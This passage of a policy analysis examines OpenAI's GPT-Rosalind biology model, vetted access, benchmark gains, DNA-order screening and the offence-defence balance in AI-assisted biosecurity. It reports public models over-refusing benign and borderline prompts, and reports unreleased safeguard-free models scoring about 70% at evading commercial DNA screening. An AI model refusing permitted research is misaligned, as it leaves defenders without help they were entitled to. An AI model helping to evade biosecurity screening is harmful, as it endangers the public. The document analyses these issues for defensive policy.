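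OpenAI's reasonable reply is that access has become much wider since the US-only launch in April. Eligible organisations in other countries have been able to apply since June, and developers of defensive tools can get the model free. CFOtech US, a technology news site, reported that qualified organisations without an Enterprise account could use an OpenAI-managed workspace, which should help those without much technical staff. Anyone can use OpenAI's free life-sciences plugin, which the company says connects its general models to more than 50 databases and tools.

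The reply is only partly convincing, because OpenAI has removed most of the geographical barriers but kept institutional requirements that small laboratories in poorer countries are the least likely to meet. The free Academic Plan also covers only US universities. A university laboratory in Nigeria would have to apply as an ordinary customer or propose a biodefence project, even if it wanted the model for the same research as a laboratory in Ohio.

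The general models aren't always a good substitute because some refuse many harmless questions, but they vary a lot. In SecureBio's tests, Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered 97–99% of the benign and borderline prompts, but its refusal rate for hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Both the scientists OpenAI turns away and, to some extent, the people it is trying to stop can therefore get help from other models.

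### Anthropic's approach and controls on data

Anthropic also gives approved organisations more freedom. It lifts some of the restrictions on its general model, whereas OpenAI trained a separate biology model to refuse less.

Keeping restrictions outside the model lets a company change them quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 came to answer far more harmless questions in a week or less, and SecureBio traced the improvement to blocks outside the model. Anthropic could presumably tighten those blocks just as fast if a customer turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI could also add a blocking classifier to GPT-Rosalind, but it can't undo the model's training for one customer overnight.

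The main weakness of both companies is that they have to trust customers to supervise their own staff and can do little about people who use a rival's model.

Some biosecurity specialists would therefore start earlier, with the data that developers use to train biological AI. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues for "managed access" to the riskiest data. Only responsible researchers could use it, and more dangerous data would get stronger protection. Yassif wants to protect the very large data sets that scientists will produce in coming years. Yassif doesn't want to remove data already on the internet, because that would probably fail and would hurt public health.

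NTI has also recommended tiered access to the most powerful biological models, in a form that stops users from easily removing the safeguards. Safeguard removal is a bigger concern for models that people download than for GPT-Rosalind, which customers can use only through OpenAI. NTI plans to define the risk tiers and build a platform to show how managed access could work.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a more detailed version for data, with five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and is unrestricted. The highest covers data on changes that could make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous. They point out that two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of the training. This is good evidence that data matters, but they acknowledge that some models can predict how well a virus will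 do from genetic sequences alone. Restricting only the more detailed experimental data might therefore not be enough.

Controls on data would apply to every developer, whereas OpenAI's vetting covers only its own models. But data controls would do little about a general language model that has already learned biology from published papers. The two approaches complement each other fairly well, since data controls limit who can build a dangerous model and vetting limits who can use it.

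Two of the proposals from Bloomfield and colleagues could also help the defenders who are shut out. The first would lift the restrictions on data about any germ causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists could share it quickly. The second would keep the most sensitive data in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems where approved researchers can run their own analyses but can take away only results that someone has checked. England already uses one, called OpenSAFELY, for health records.

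A regional institute could run something similar for small laboratories, so they would not each need a security department. OpenAI currently bans sharing access to GPT-Rosalind with outsiders, which would prevent this arrangement for that model.

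## What the model adds to defensive work

Trusted access shuts out some honest scientists and will sometimes let in a dishonest one. Those drawbacks are worth accepting only if GPT-Rosalind gives approved teams something they couldn't get from a public model. In June 2026 it gave them slightly better answers and, probably, far fewer refusals. OpenAI's public models have improved since then, so most of GPT-Rosalind's remaining advantage is that approved teams can ask questions a public model would probably refuse.

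### How much better the model is

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 started out as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows roughly what its extra training in biology added. OpenAI published these scores in June:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
| LifeSciBench (whole research tasks) | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| Labwork Bench (effects of changing a procedure) | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
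| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 53.3% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |

The medicinal chemistry test covers turning a molecule into a drug. A model has to read drawings of molecules, predict how potent or toxic a drug would be, and work out how a chemist could make it. Both models failed about three-quarters of the tasks.

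LifeSciBench comes closer to a scientist's whole job. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes research as interpreting incomplete evidence, reconciling conflicting results and deciding what to do next, and the tasks imitate that. The gap between GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 looks larger under stricter marking. *LLM Benchmark Watch* (2026), an automated news digest, gives pass rates of 36% for GPT-Rosalind and about 26% for GPT-5.5. Both pairs of figures can be right if the higher ones include partial credit, because a rise in the average score from 59 to 63, for example, can come with a much larger rise in the pass rate.

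Each Labwork Bench question describes a change to a step in a real laboratory procedure, and the model has to predict how the change affects the result. OpenAI kept the data private, so neither model could have seen the answers in training.

The largest gain was 9.2 points on TroubleshootingBench, the test with planted mistakes, or about 14 more correct answers out of 156. But OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power per question, and it scored 49.6%. A team could therefore get about 60% of the improvement by giving the general model more computing power.

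ProtocolQA is a similar test with 108 questions about well-known published procedures. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.5 on it, and their scores differed by a single question. It's odd that the extra training helped so much with unpublished procedures and not at all with published ones. Perhaps the training data resembled the first test more than the second. Perhaps some of the gain on the first test is luck, as OpenAI gives no margins of error.

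The specialised model did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote that this was the only safety test on which it fell behind, although the company's own figures also put it marginally behind on ProtocolQA and on designing DNA sequences. These gaps are too small to worry about, but they suggest that a team working on viruses shouldn't assume the specialised model will give better answers.

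The gain in ability was real but modest. A laboratory that asked 100 troubleshooting questions could expect about nine more correct answers but would still get 47 wrong ones, so someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones would have to check all 100.

OpenAI's advertising makes the gain look bigger. In early December, its product page listed a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on its genomics test. In the June scores, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 21.6%, while the average answer shrank from 24,270 tokens to 16,721. Dividing accuracy by length gives the 53.7% increase, nearly all of it from shorter answers. Shorter answers cost less, which is useful to a nonprofit with a small budget, but they won't help it find something that GPT-5.5 would have missed.

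The other three percentages on the page can also be calculated from the June scores. So OpenAI was still advertising an improvement over GPT-5.5 after it had released two newer generations of its general model.

### What permission is worth

These scores leave out the value of fewer refusals, which could be substantial. Suppose GPT-5.5 refused 30 out of 100 troubleshooting questions, a made-up rate, and answered 44.1% of the rest correctly. Its user would get about 31 correct answers. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused none, its user would get 53. Of the 22 additional correct answers, about nine would come from greater ability and 13 from fewer refusals.

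The two effects are equal when the public model refuses about 21% of the questions. The refusal rate for sensitive work could easily be higher, since Claude Opus 5.5 was still refusing more than 40% of benign and borderline prompts in early November.

A public model will rarely refuse questions from a team modelling how flu spreads through schools or designing a better air filter. It may often refuse questions from a team developing a treatment for a dangerous virus. Vetted access therefore helps most with the most dual-use research, where a vetting mistake would also do the most harm.

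OpenAI could give that permission without a specialised model, through its separate scheme for general models. If a defender can get the newest general model with fewer refusals, the only advantage of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is its extra training, which seems to add a few points, judging by the June scores.

OpenAI's staff don't claim a dramatic difference for routine work. Buntz asked what changes when GPT-Rosalind replaces the default model in the company's life-sciences plugins. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, said that GPT-Rosalind brings deeper knowledge of biochemistry to interpreting results, "but the workflows will run well with GPT-5.5". Jiao's colleague Yunyun Wang added that users could expect higher and more consistent performance from the specialised model.

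Sponsored developers also get the model free. A small group might value that more than the ability or the permission, though OpenAI could just as easily sponsor access to a general model.

### How long the lead lasts

GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released on 3 June, had only a short lead in ability. On 9 July OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, a family of general models it also treats as High in biology, and on 6 August it brought an updated version to ChatGPT subscribers. The next generation followed in the autumn, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as state-of-the-art in science, among other fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

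Most approved customers are in the Discovery tier, which still uses GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is almost certainly better at virology. SecureBio measured it at about 61% on its virology test, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 51.2% on the SecureBio questions that OpenAI used in June. The two tests may not have been identical, but GPT-5.5 got similar scores from both organisations (52.0% and 53.7%), so differences in testing probably don't explain the ten-point gap.

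General models are also improving at practical laboratory work, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had its clearest advantage. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November, introduced a test of 100 routine tasks, such as interpreting ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The June ranking may therefore no longer hold, though these results don't prove that GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at laboratory work.

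GPT-Rosalind-6 may have restored the lead for the few organisations in the Research tier. OpenAI's addendum of 30 October again covers medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, but has no section on Labwork Bench. The new safety tests cover the function of a human protein, the packaging of a virus shell used in gene therapy, how coronaviruses enter cells, and how bacterial viruses and small rings of DNA evolve together. These topics are closer to biodefence than most of the June tests were. For a defender choosing a model, though, the useful comparison is with GPT-6.2 Astra, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is now easy to beat.

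The lead that defenders get from having permission to use the model should last longer, probably until attackers can run an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so if the gap in biology is six months to a year, an open model will match it between October 2026 and April 2027. The lead that defenders gained in June could therefore be ending already or have a few months left.

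This is only a rough estimate. Open models might be further behind in biology than in other subjects if their developers leave risky data out of the training, and the largest models need expensive hardware. But attackers don't have to wait for an open model if a rival company's public model, such as Grok 4.7, answers their questions.

If OpenAI gives defenders a better model every few months, they can stay roughly the same distance ahead of whatever attackers have. But they would have to keep qualifying for the newest version, which most approved customers currently can't use.

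Attackers might also match the capabilities of specialised biological AI tools rather than those of GPT-Rosalind itself. Some of these tools are available only to approved users or were trained without risky data. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that general AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate such tools from published papers, public data and open-source software. Restricting the original tools would then achieve less.

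The best evidence of what the model adds to defensive work is indirect. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards rebuilt published tools. But papers described those tools, and a tool whose developers kept the important details secret would be harder to rebuild. The public also can't use the version that was tested.

Many specialised tools aren't scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has a database of 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024. Developers made 253 of them by adapting an existing model, which is usually much cheaper than starting from scratch. Many people find it harder to choose the right tool and interpret its output than to get one. General agents are getting better at both, which will help small public-health laboratories as well as attackers.

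The Forum suggests that developers consider using trusted access to prioritize safe and defensive uses before opening these tools more widely. OpenAI has the same policy, but it is a member of the Forum, so the suggestion is hardly an independent endorsement.

Defenders in the Discovery tier therefore have access to little or no more capability than the general public. They are permitted to use it in ways the public is not, but that lead may last only months, which might be enough for a screening company but probably not for a vaccine developer.

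### Screening DNA orders

By early December, none of the first partners seems to have published a measured result from using GPT-Rosalind, although a technical report or conference talk could easily have gone unnoticed. In May, OpenAI mostly described the partners' plans. Fourth Eon was looking forward to testing the model, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build it into a system. Only Lawrence Livermore described work already in progress. Six months is too short to develop a new drug, so the lack of drug results isn't a bad sign, but it is long enough to test whether a model helps someone review a DNA order.

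Fourth Eon is trying to prevent attacks by developing function-based screening, which tries to work out what a piece of DNA would do. The more traditional method looks for similarities to sequences already known to be dangerous, so it can miss unfamiliar threats. This matters more now that AI can help design proteins that don't closely resemble anything in nature.

Gary Abel, Fourth Eon's chief scientist, said the company would test GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyse sequences and write detailed threat assessments. Writing the assessments is probably the more realistic use for now. In one of OpenAI's June tests, the model was given five very similar designed proteins and had to find the only one that attached to its target. It succeeded on 3.1% of the problems, even with four attempts at each, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose by choosing designs that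 a specialised tool had rated highly, and a screener rarely has to make such fine distinctions. Still, it would be unwise to let the model decide on its own what a sequence does.

The model could do more good by running specialised tools, gathering relevant papers and explaining to a human reviewer why an order looks suspicious. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flagged order and the model cuts that to 20, the same staff can examine 50% more orders. These numbers are invented, but a screening company could measure the real ones in a few weeks.

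Any new screening system also has to improve on existing ones. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, offers DNA makers free software that encrypts orders to keep customers' designs private and checks them against known hazards and predicted variants of those hazards. A system built with GPT-Rosalind would be worth having if it caught dangerous orders that SecureDNA missed, or raised fewer false alarms. It would also have to keep designs private, which is harder if a language model on another company's servers processes each order.

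Better screening is fairly urgent. In SecureBio's tests, the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% and 72.8%, respectively, on evading commercial screening software. Neither version is public. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools can catch some AI-altered sequences but will need continual updating.

### Engineering proteins

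The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen mutant enzymes faster. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a mutant is a slightly altered version of one. Scientists might start with an enzyme that breaks down a toxin slowly and look for a mutant that works quickly enough to treat someone who has been poisoned.

A laboratory can't test every possible mutant of an enzyme. A protein such as an enzyme is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. An enzyme with 300 amino acids has 300 × 19 = 5,700 variants that differ from it by one amino acid, and about 16 million that differ by two. A laboratory might be able to test a few thousand. Even a modest improvement in choosing which ones to test could therefore save months, as long as the model chooses better than the specialised software that laboratories already use.

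The 3.1% score suggests that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 couldn't do this alone. OpenAI's general models have probably overtaken it here too, given laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models can bind to their targets. OpenAI also had those models redesign the part of an antibody that binds to its target. The binding results, which were produced without GPT-Rosalind, bear fairly directly on countermeasures.

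The laboratory could still benefit, because a good platform lets its owners replace one model with another. The programme's lasting contribution would then be the platform, and GPT-Rosalind would be one of several parts.

### Designing countermeasures at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with supercomputers, simulations and laboratory tests to design and evaluate medical countermeasures, a more complete system than any language model could provide. Shankar Sundaram, who directs its Bioresilience Incubator, said the laboratory was examining how advanced AI could help its scientists interpret complex data, identify stronger candidates, and connect designs and simulations with experimental results more efficiently.

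The last of these may be the most useful. People who run simulations and people who run experiments often store their data differently and have different ideas about what counts as a good result. A model that can read both sets of files might save them a lot of tedious work. Sundaram said only that these efforts "may help" strengthen the scientific basis for preparedness.

If Livermore produces a good drug candidate, it will be difficult to tell how much GPT-Rosalind contributed. Before the model existed, Livermore scientists and their partners had already used computers to redesign a Covid-19 antibody that had stopped working well against the Omicron variant, and restored much of its effectiveness. To judge the model's contribution, the laboratory would need to record which candidates came from it and what its scientists would have chosen without it.

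### Vaccines and the Ebola outbreak

CEPI, the vaccine partnership, has the most ambitious goal of the four. Its 100 Days Mission is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new epidemic threat. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was very fast by historical standards.

When OpenAI gave CEPI access in May, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus was under way. Bundibugyo is a less common relative of the Zaire virus, which has caused most large Ebola outbreaks. The licensed Ebola vaccines target Zaire, so health workers couldn't expect them to give the same protection against Bundibugyo.

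GPT-Rosalind could help CEPI compare vaccine candidates, summarise what scientists know about a neglected virus, or draft plans for a trial. But OpenAI announced only that CEPI would have access. It didn't describe any particular use during the outbreak or report that the model had saved time. Virology was also the subject on which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was weaker than the general model it came from, and CEPI works almost entirely on viruses.

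Even a successful Bundibugyo vaccine wouldn't show that the model had helped, because scientists had been working on vaccines against the virus for years before 2026. CEPI could log each task it gives the model, how long similar tasks used to take, and whether its experts accepted the result. Such a log would be weaker evidence than an experiment but much stronger than a press release.

### Measured results outside the programme

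There is decent evidence that AI can speed up some parts of biology. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Biologists in almost every field use molecular cloning to copy a chosen piece of DNA.

That is an impressive number for one step, but it doesn't make a whole project 79 times faster, because a team that already had enough copies may gain nothing from more. The result supports OpenAI's claim that AI makes biologists more productive, but not its claim that defenders need a restricted model, because GPT-5 was a general model that the public had been using for months.

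The most striking reported use of GPT-Rosalind is in brain research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) describes a project by OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Scientists had switched off 1,947 disease-related genes in mice and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working in parallel, analyzed the results in 32 minutes.

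A person would need far longer than 32 minutes to read that much data, but the analysis produced proposed explanations that scientists still have to test in the laboratory. If one in ten is right, the scientists have saved a lot of time, but if only one in a thousand is, they may spend longer ruling out bad ideas than they saved on the analysis. Similarly, if an AI system searched sewage data for new outbreaks and sent a health agency hundreds of warnings a day, its usefulness would depend on how many of them were right.

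### The companies OpenAI has invested in

OpenAI has also invested in biodefence start-ups, but it would be a mistake to count their achievements as results of Rosalind Biodefense. The investments began before the programme and gave OpenAI a financial stake in the companies, whereas the programme gives developers free use of a model.

Red Queen Bio is the better documented of the two main examples. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*, reports that it has raised $36 million in total. OpenAI led a $15 million round, which Red Queen Bio announced in November 2025. Nikolai Eroshenko and Hannu Rajaniemi founded the company that year as an offshoot of the biotechnology company HelixNano.

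Red Queen Bio uses AI to design antibodies that attach tightly to viruses. It makes the candidates in cells, tests them, and uses the results to improve the next designs. Eroshenko explains that the tighter an antibody binds, the less of it each patient needs. In a pandemic, cutting the dose to a tenth could let a factory treat ten times as many people with the same amount of antibody.

The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and later wants to work on coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox. It says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens. It plans its first clinical trials in 2027, so it can't yet show that any of its antibodies protect people.

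Red Queen Bio aims to scale up defences faster than frontier AI improves, which closely matches the idea of defensive acceleration. But Constantin doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind, and the money paid for laboratories and staff as well as computing. If the antibodies work, they will be evidence that investing in defence is a good idea, but little evidence about whether a defender needs privileged access to a language model.

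Valthos launched publicly in October 2025 with $30 million from investors including OpenAI. It develops software to identify biological threats quickly and help update countermeasures against them. None of the four partners above described an outbreak warning system as its project, so this software would fill a gap. A useful product from Valthos would be a return on OpenAI's investment, but it would be evidence of GPT-Rosalind's value only if the company could show that the model had made the difference.

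### A trial that would measure the benefit

Researchers could test whether GPT-Rosalind helps defenders, much as Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped novices. DNA screening companies would be a good place to start, because their reviewers handle many similar orders and researchers can know the right answer for each.

The trial would randomly assign test orders to three groups:

- reviewers using the best public model with its normal safeguards
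- reviewers using the same general model with fewer refusals
- reviewers using GPT-Rosalind

All three groups would have the same specialised tools. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of permission, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the biology training. Defenders already have public models, so comparing GPT-Rosalind with no AI at all would exaggerate its benefit, although that comparison would be easier.

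The study would mainly measure how many dangerous orders each group missed, how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged, and how long each review took. The researchers should count refusals as failures to help, not exclude them as SecureBio does when it measures knowledge. They could use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous sequences. The people grading the decisions shouldn't know which model a reviewer had.

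Such a trial needn't be very large. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a saving of six minutes. They would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 6² ≈ 98 orders in each group. Detecting a fall in missed threats from 10% to 5% would take about 430 dangerous test orders per group. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

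The laboratory trial with novices had trouble because only nine people finished the main task, so a trial of defenders should measure something that happens often. For enzymes, that could be the share of chosen mutants that work better than the original. If this share is 10% with the usual software and 15% with the model, testing about 680 mutants per group would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing that many by hand would be a lot of work, but an automated laboratory could manage it.

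Rodriguez and colleagues found the models' bad advice only by going back through the novices' conversations, so researchers should also keep a record of what the defenders asked and what they did with the answers. If GPT-Rosalind made no difference, the record might show whether its advice was wrong, people ignored it, or they were waiting for supplies.

A cheaper first step would be to test the models on experiments with unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics and asked a model to estimate the chance that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Livermore or CEPI could do the same with a few hundred old results from its own files. If a model can't identify which past candidates worked, it probably won't help much in choosing new ones.

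OpenAI promised in its action plan to measure how much its models improve defence, and it has the money and partners to do so. Ideally, an outside group would run the trial, register the main outcome in advance and be free to publish any result. The group would also need to repeat the trial with new models, using fresh test orders each time, because a result for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would already be out of date.

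## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model

A trial might show that GPT-Rosalind makes defenders faster without showing that it makes society safer, because attackers will probably get an equally good model eventually. If such a model saves an attacker a year but a vaccine maker only a week, attackers gain more from it.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. People often measure it by cost. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

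Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from the same model, because they are solving different problems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone made with a weaker model.

The balance can also shift as both sides put in more effort. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed this with a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find *n* of them at random. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker is left with those it found that the defender missed, which on average number *n* × (10 − *n*) ÷ 10.

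| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border and a big enough one can fill them. They show that four conditions are enough to produce it:

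- A defender who fully covers one point stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Before then, the attacker can find at least one weakly covered point.
- The attack fails if it fails everywhere, but one success is enough to do real damage.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in a salvo of ten gets through on average. In a salvo of 100, ten get through on average, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors.

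Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether biology is more like software flaws or missiles seems to depend on what defenders try to cover. Defenders will never have a vaccine ready for each of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens and their countless possible variants. But germs can enter the human body in only a few ways, and defenders could conceivably cover those. Greater investment can favour defenders only if they make it, though, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out about cybersecurity.

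### The case for offence

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Aveggio and colleagues identified five broad asymmetries between attack and defence in biology. Four favour the attacker, according to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Germs multiply faster than people can develop vaccines. Making a pathogen costs far less than protecting a population from it. Attackers choose the agent, the time and the place, so defenders must prepare for every possibility. Attackers can also try again after failing, whereas a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

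The last point is a little overstated, since an attacker who fails may go to prison, and a defence that comes too late for some people can still save others. But the first three are hard to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

An attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, while a countermeasure has to go through safety tests, clinical trials, manufacture and distribution. *The Defender's Advantage*, a newsletter essay that is optimistic about defence, says that scientists designed one Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the first volunteer received it after about 65 days. The first fully tested vaccine still took 326 days. Even if AI had produced the design instantly, people would have got the vaccine only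 days sooner.

AI could still save time in other ways, for example by choosing a design that is less likely to fail in trials. But even a vaccine developed very quickly can arrive too late. Suppose infections double every three days and nothing slows them down. One infection becomes more than eight billion after 33 doublings, which takes 99 days. CEPI's 100 days would start only when someone recognised the threat, some time after the first infection. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so this is close to the worst case, but it shows why vaccines can't be the only defence.

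Software is much easier to repair. In a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code, according to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A software company can release a patch overnight and withdraw it in the morning if it breaks something, but a vaccine maker can't undo a dose already given, which is one reason regulators insist on trials.

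Publishing a weakness may help defenders less in biology than in software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, partly because programmers respond to known flaws by changing the code. If someone published a way to evade a vaccine, attackers would know it the same day, but defenders might need a year to produce a new vaccine.

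### The case for defence

The fifth asymmetry in the RAND paper favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to scientific knowledge. They can also recruit publicly, share data, order supplies legally and ask colleagues for help, while attackers have to do everything in secret.

An attacker may need to succeed only once, but every step of the attack has to work. Suppose an attack requires six steps, each with an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that all six work is about 1.6%. If AI raises the chance for two of the steps to 80%, the overall chance rises to 4%. The attack would still fail 96% of the time, but it would be more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as before.

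Some of those steps are physical. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, in an article that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She adds that viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious, not both, and that this trade-off is hard to overcome.

Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. Kaelber writes that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways. The share of designed proteins that bind to their target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, so a small team can now do what once took a large one. But attackers still need essential supplies to manufacture a virus, and Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures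 before they cause harm.

Kaelber concludes that the most important defence is the ability to counter known viruses. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that preparing drugs and vaccines for a list of known threats works well against nature but not against a determined adversary, who can pick something that isn't on the list. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity* also argues for broad defences, but allows that attackers may be slow to switch to a different threat. In a state programme, for example, the smallpox experts may want to keep their budget and keep working on smallpox.

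Kaelber is probably right about the most likely threats over the next few years, including natural ones. The argument for broad defences gets stronger as AI makes it easier to design new threats.

### Defences that work against unknown germs

Respirators, clean air and broad detection can work against an unidentified germ. *The Four Pillars* favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They typically block at least 99% of particles, cost less than $50, can be used for six months before the filter needs replacing, and can be stored for more than ten years. If two people wear masks that filter the air they breathe in and out, about one particle in 10,000 passes between them.

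The essay estimates that the United States would need to protect 12 million to 45 million essential workers to keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion.

These figures assume that people wear the masks properly and have somewhere safe to eat and sleep. The essay predicts that fear would make people careful in a true catastrophe. That is plausible, but many people would have to start being careful before they had seen much of the danger.

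Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, examined similar defences for RAND. They considered a disease that spreads very fast, one that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, and one that persists in the environment. They found it plausible that physical defences could protect the United States in all three cases until drugs or vaccines arrived. But they deliberately assumed a nearly ideal response, with swift officials and wide public compliance, so their findings don't show that a real government would get the equipment to people in time.

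### A worked model

A simple equation helps to show how much better defences have to get:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss × share that defence fails to stop

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of releasing something that would kill 100,000 people if nobody responded, and defence prevents half of those deaths. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 a year. These numbers are all invented. The table shows what happens if AI increases the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds.

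| Attempts × success | Expected deaths if defence still stops 50% | Share defence must stop to keep deaths at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | 50% |
| Doubles | 10,000 | 75% |
| Five times higher | 25,000 | 90% |
| Ten times higher | 50,000 | 95% |

To keep harm from rising, defence has to cut the share of the threat that gets through by the same factor that AI increases the threat. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the threat would be four times as large, and a defence that had stopped 50% of it would have to stop 87.5%.

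A defender with the same model may therefore improve a great deal and still fall behind. Going from 50% to 75% would be a major achievement for a public-health system, but in this example it would only keep deaths at the same level.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the effect of AI that lets an extra 10% of people with science, technology, engineering or mathematics degrees make a virus in a laboratory, and also helps them plan an attack. Without new protections, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Defences that now stop half the harm would have to stop about 93% to cancel out that sevenfold increase. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

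In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI's o3 had already done by April 2025. But novices in the laboratory trial got no clear benefit from AI even though they had access to o3, and forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues linked even a fivefold laboratory uplift to only a doubling of the risk.

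For 2025 models, a doubling therefore looks more plausible than a factor of five or seven. The multiplier may be higher for the much stronger models of late 2026.

The institute's experts also thought that protections could undo most of the increase, even without a new vaccine. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered that to 0.4% if the leading models were also proprietary and hard to misuse, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate may be too optimistic now, because open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones.

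### When defences arrive after attackers catch up

The model above leaves out time. If a defence takes longer to build than the defenders' lead lasts, attackers will have the capability before the protection is ready. The length of this exposed period is the building time minus the lead.

Suppose the lead is six months, in line with the rough estimate for GPT-Rosalind. The first two building times in the table are invented. The third comes from RAND's August 2026 plan of nine defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the hardest of the nine would take more than four years.

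| Defence | Building time | Exposed period | Exposed period if AI cuts building time by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to DNA screening | 4 months | None | None |
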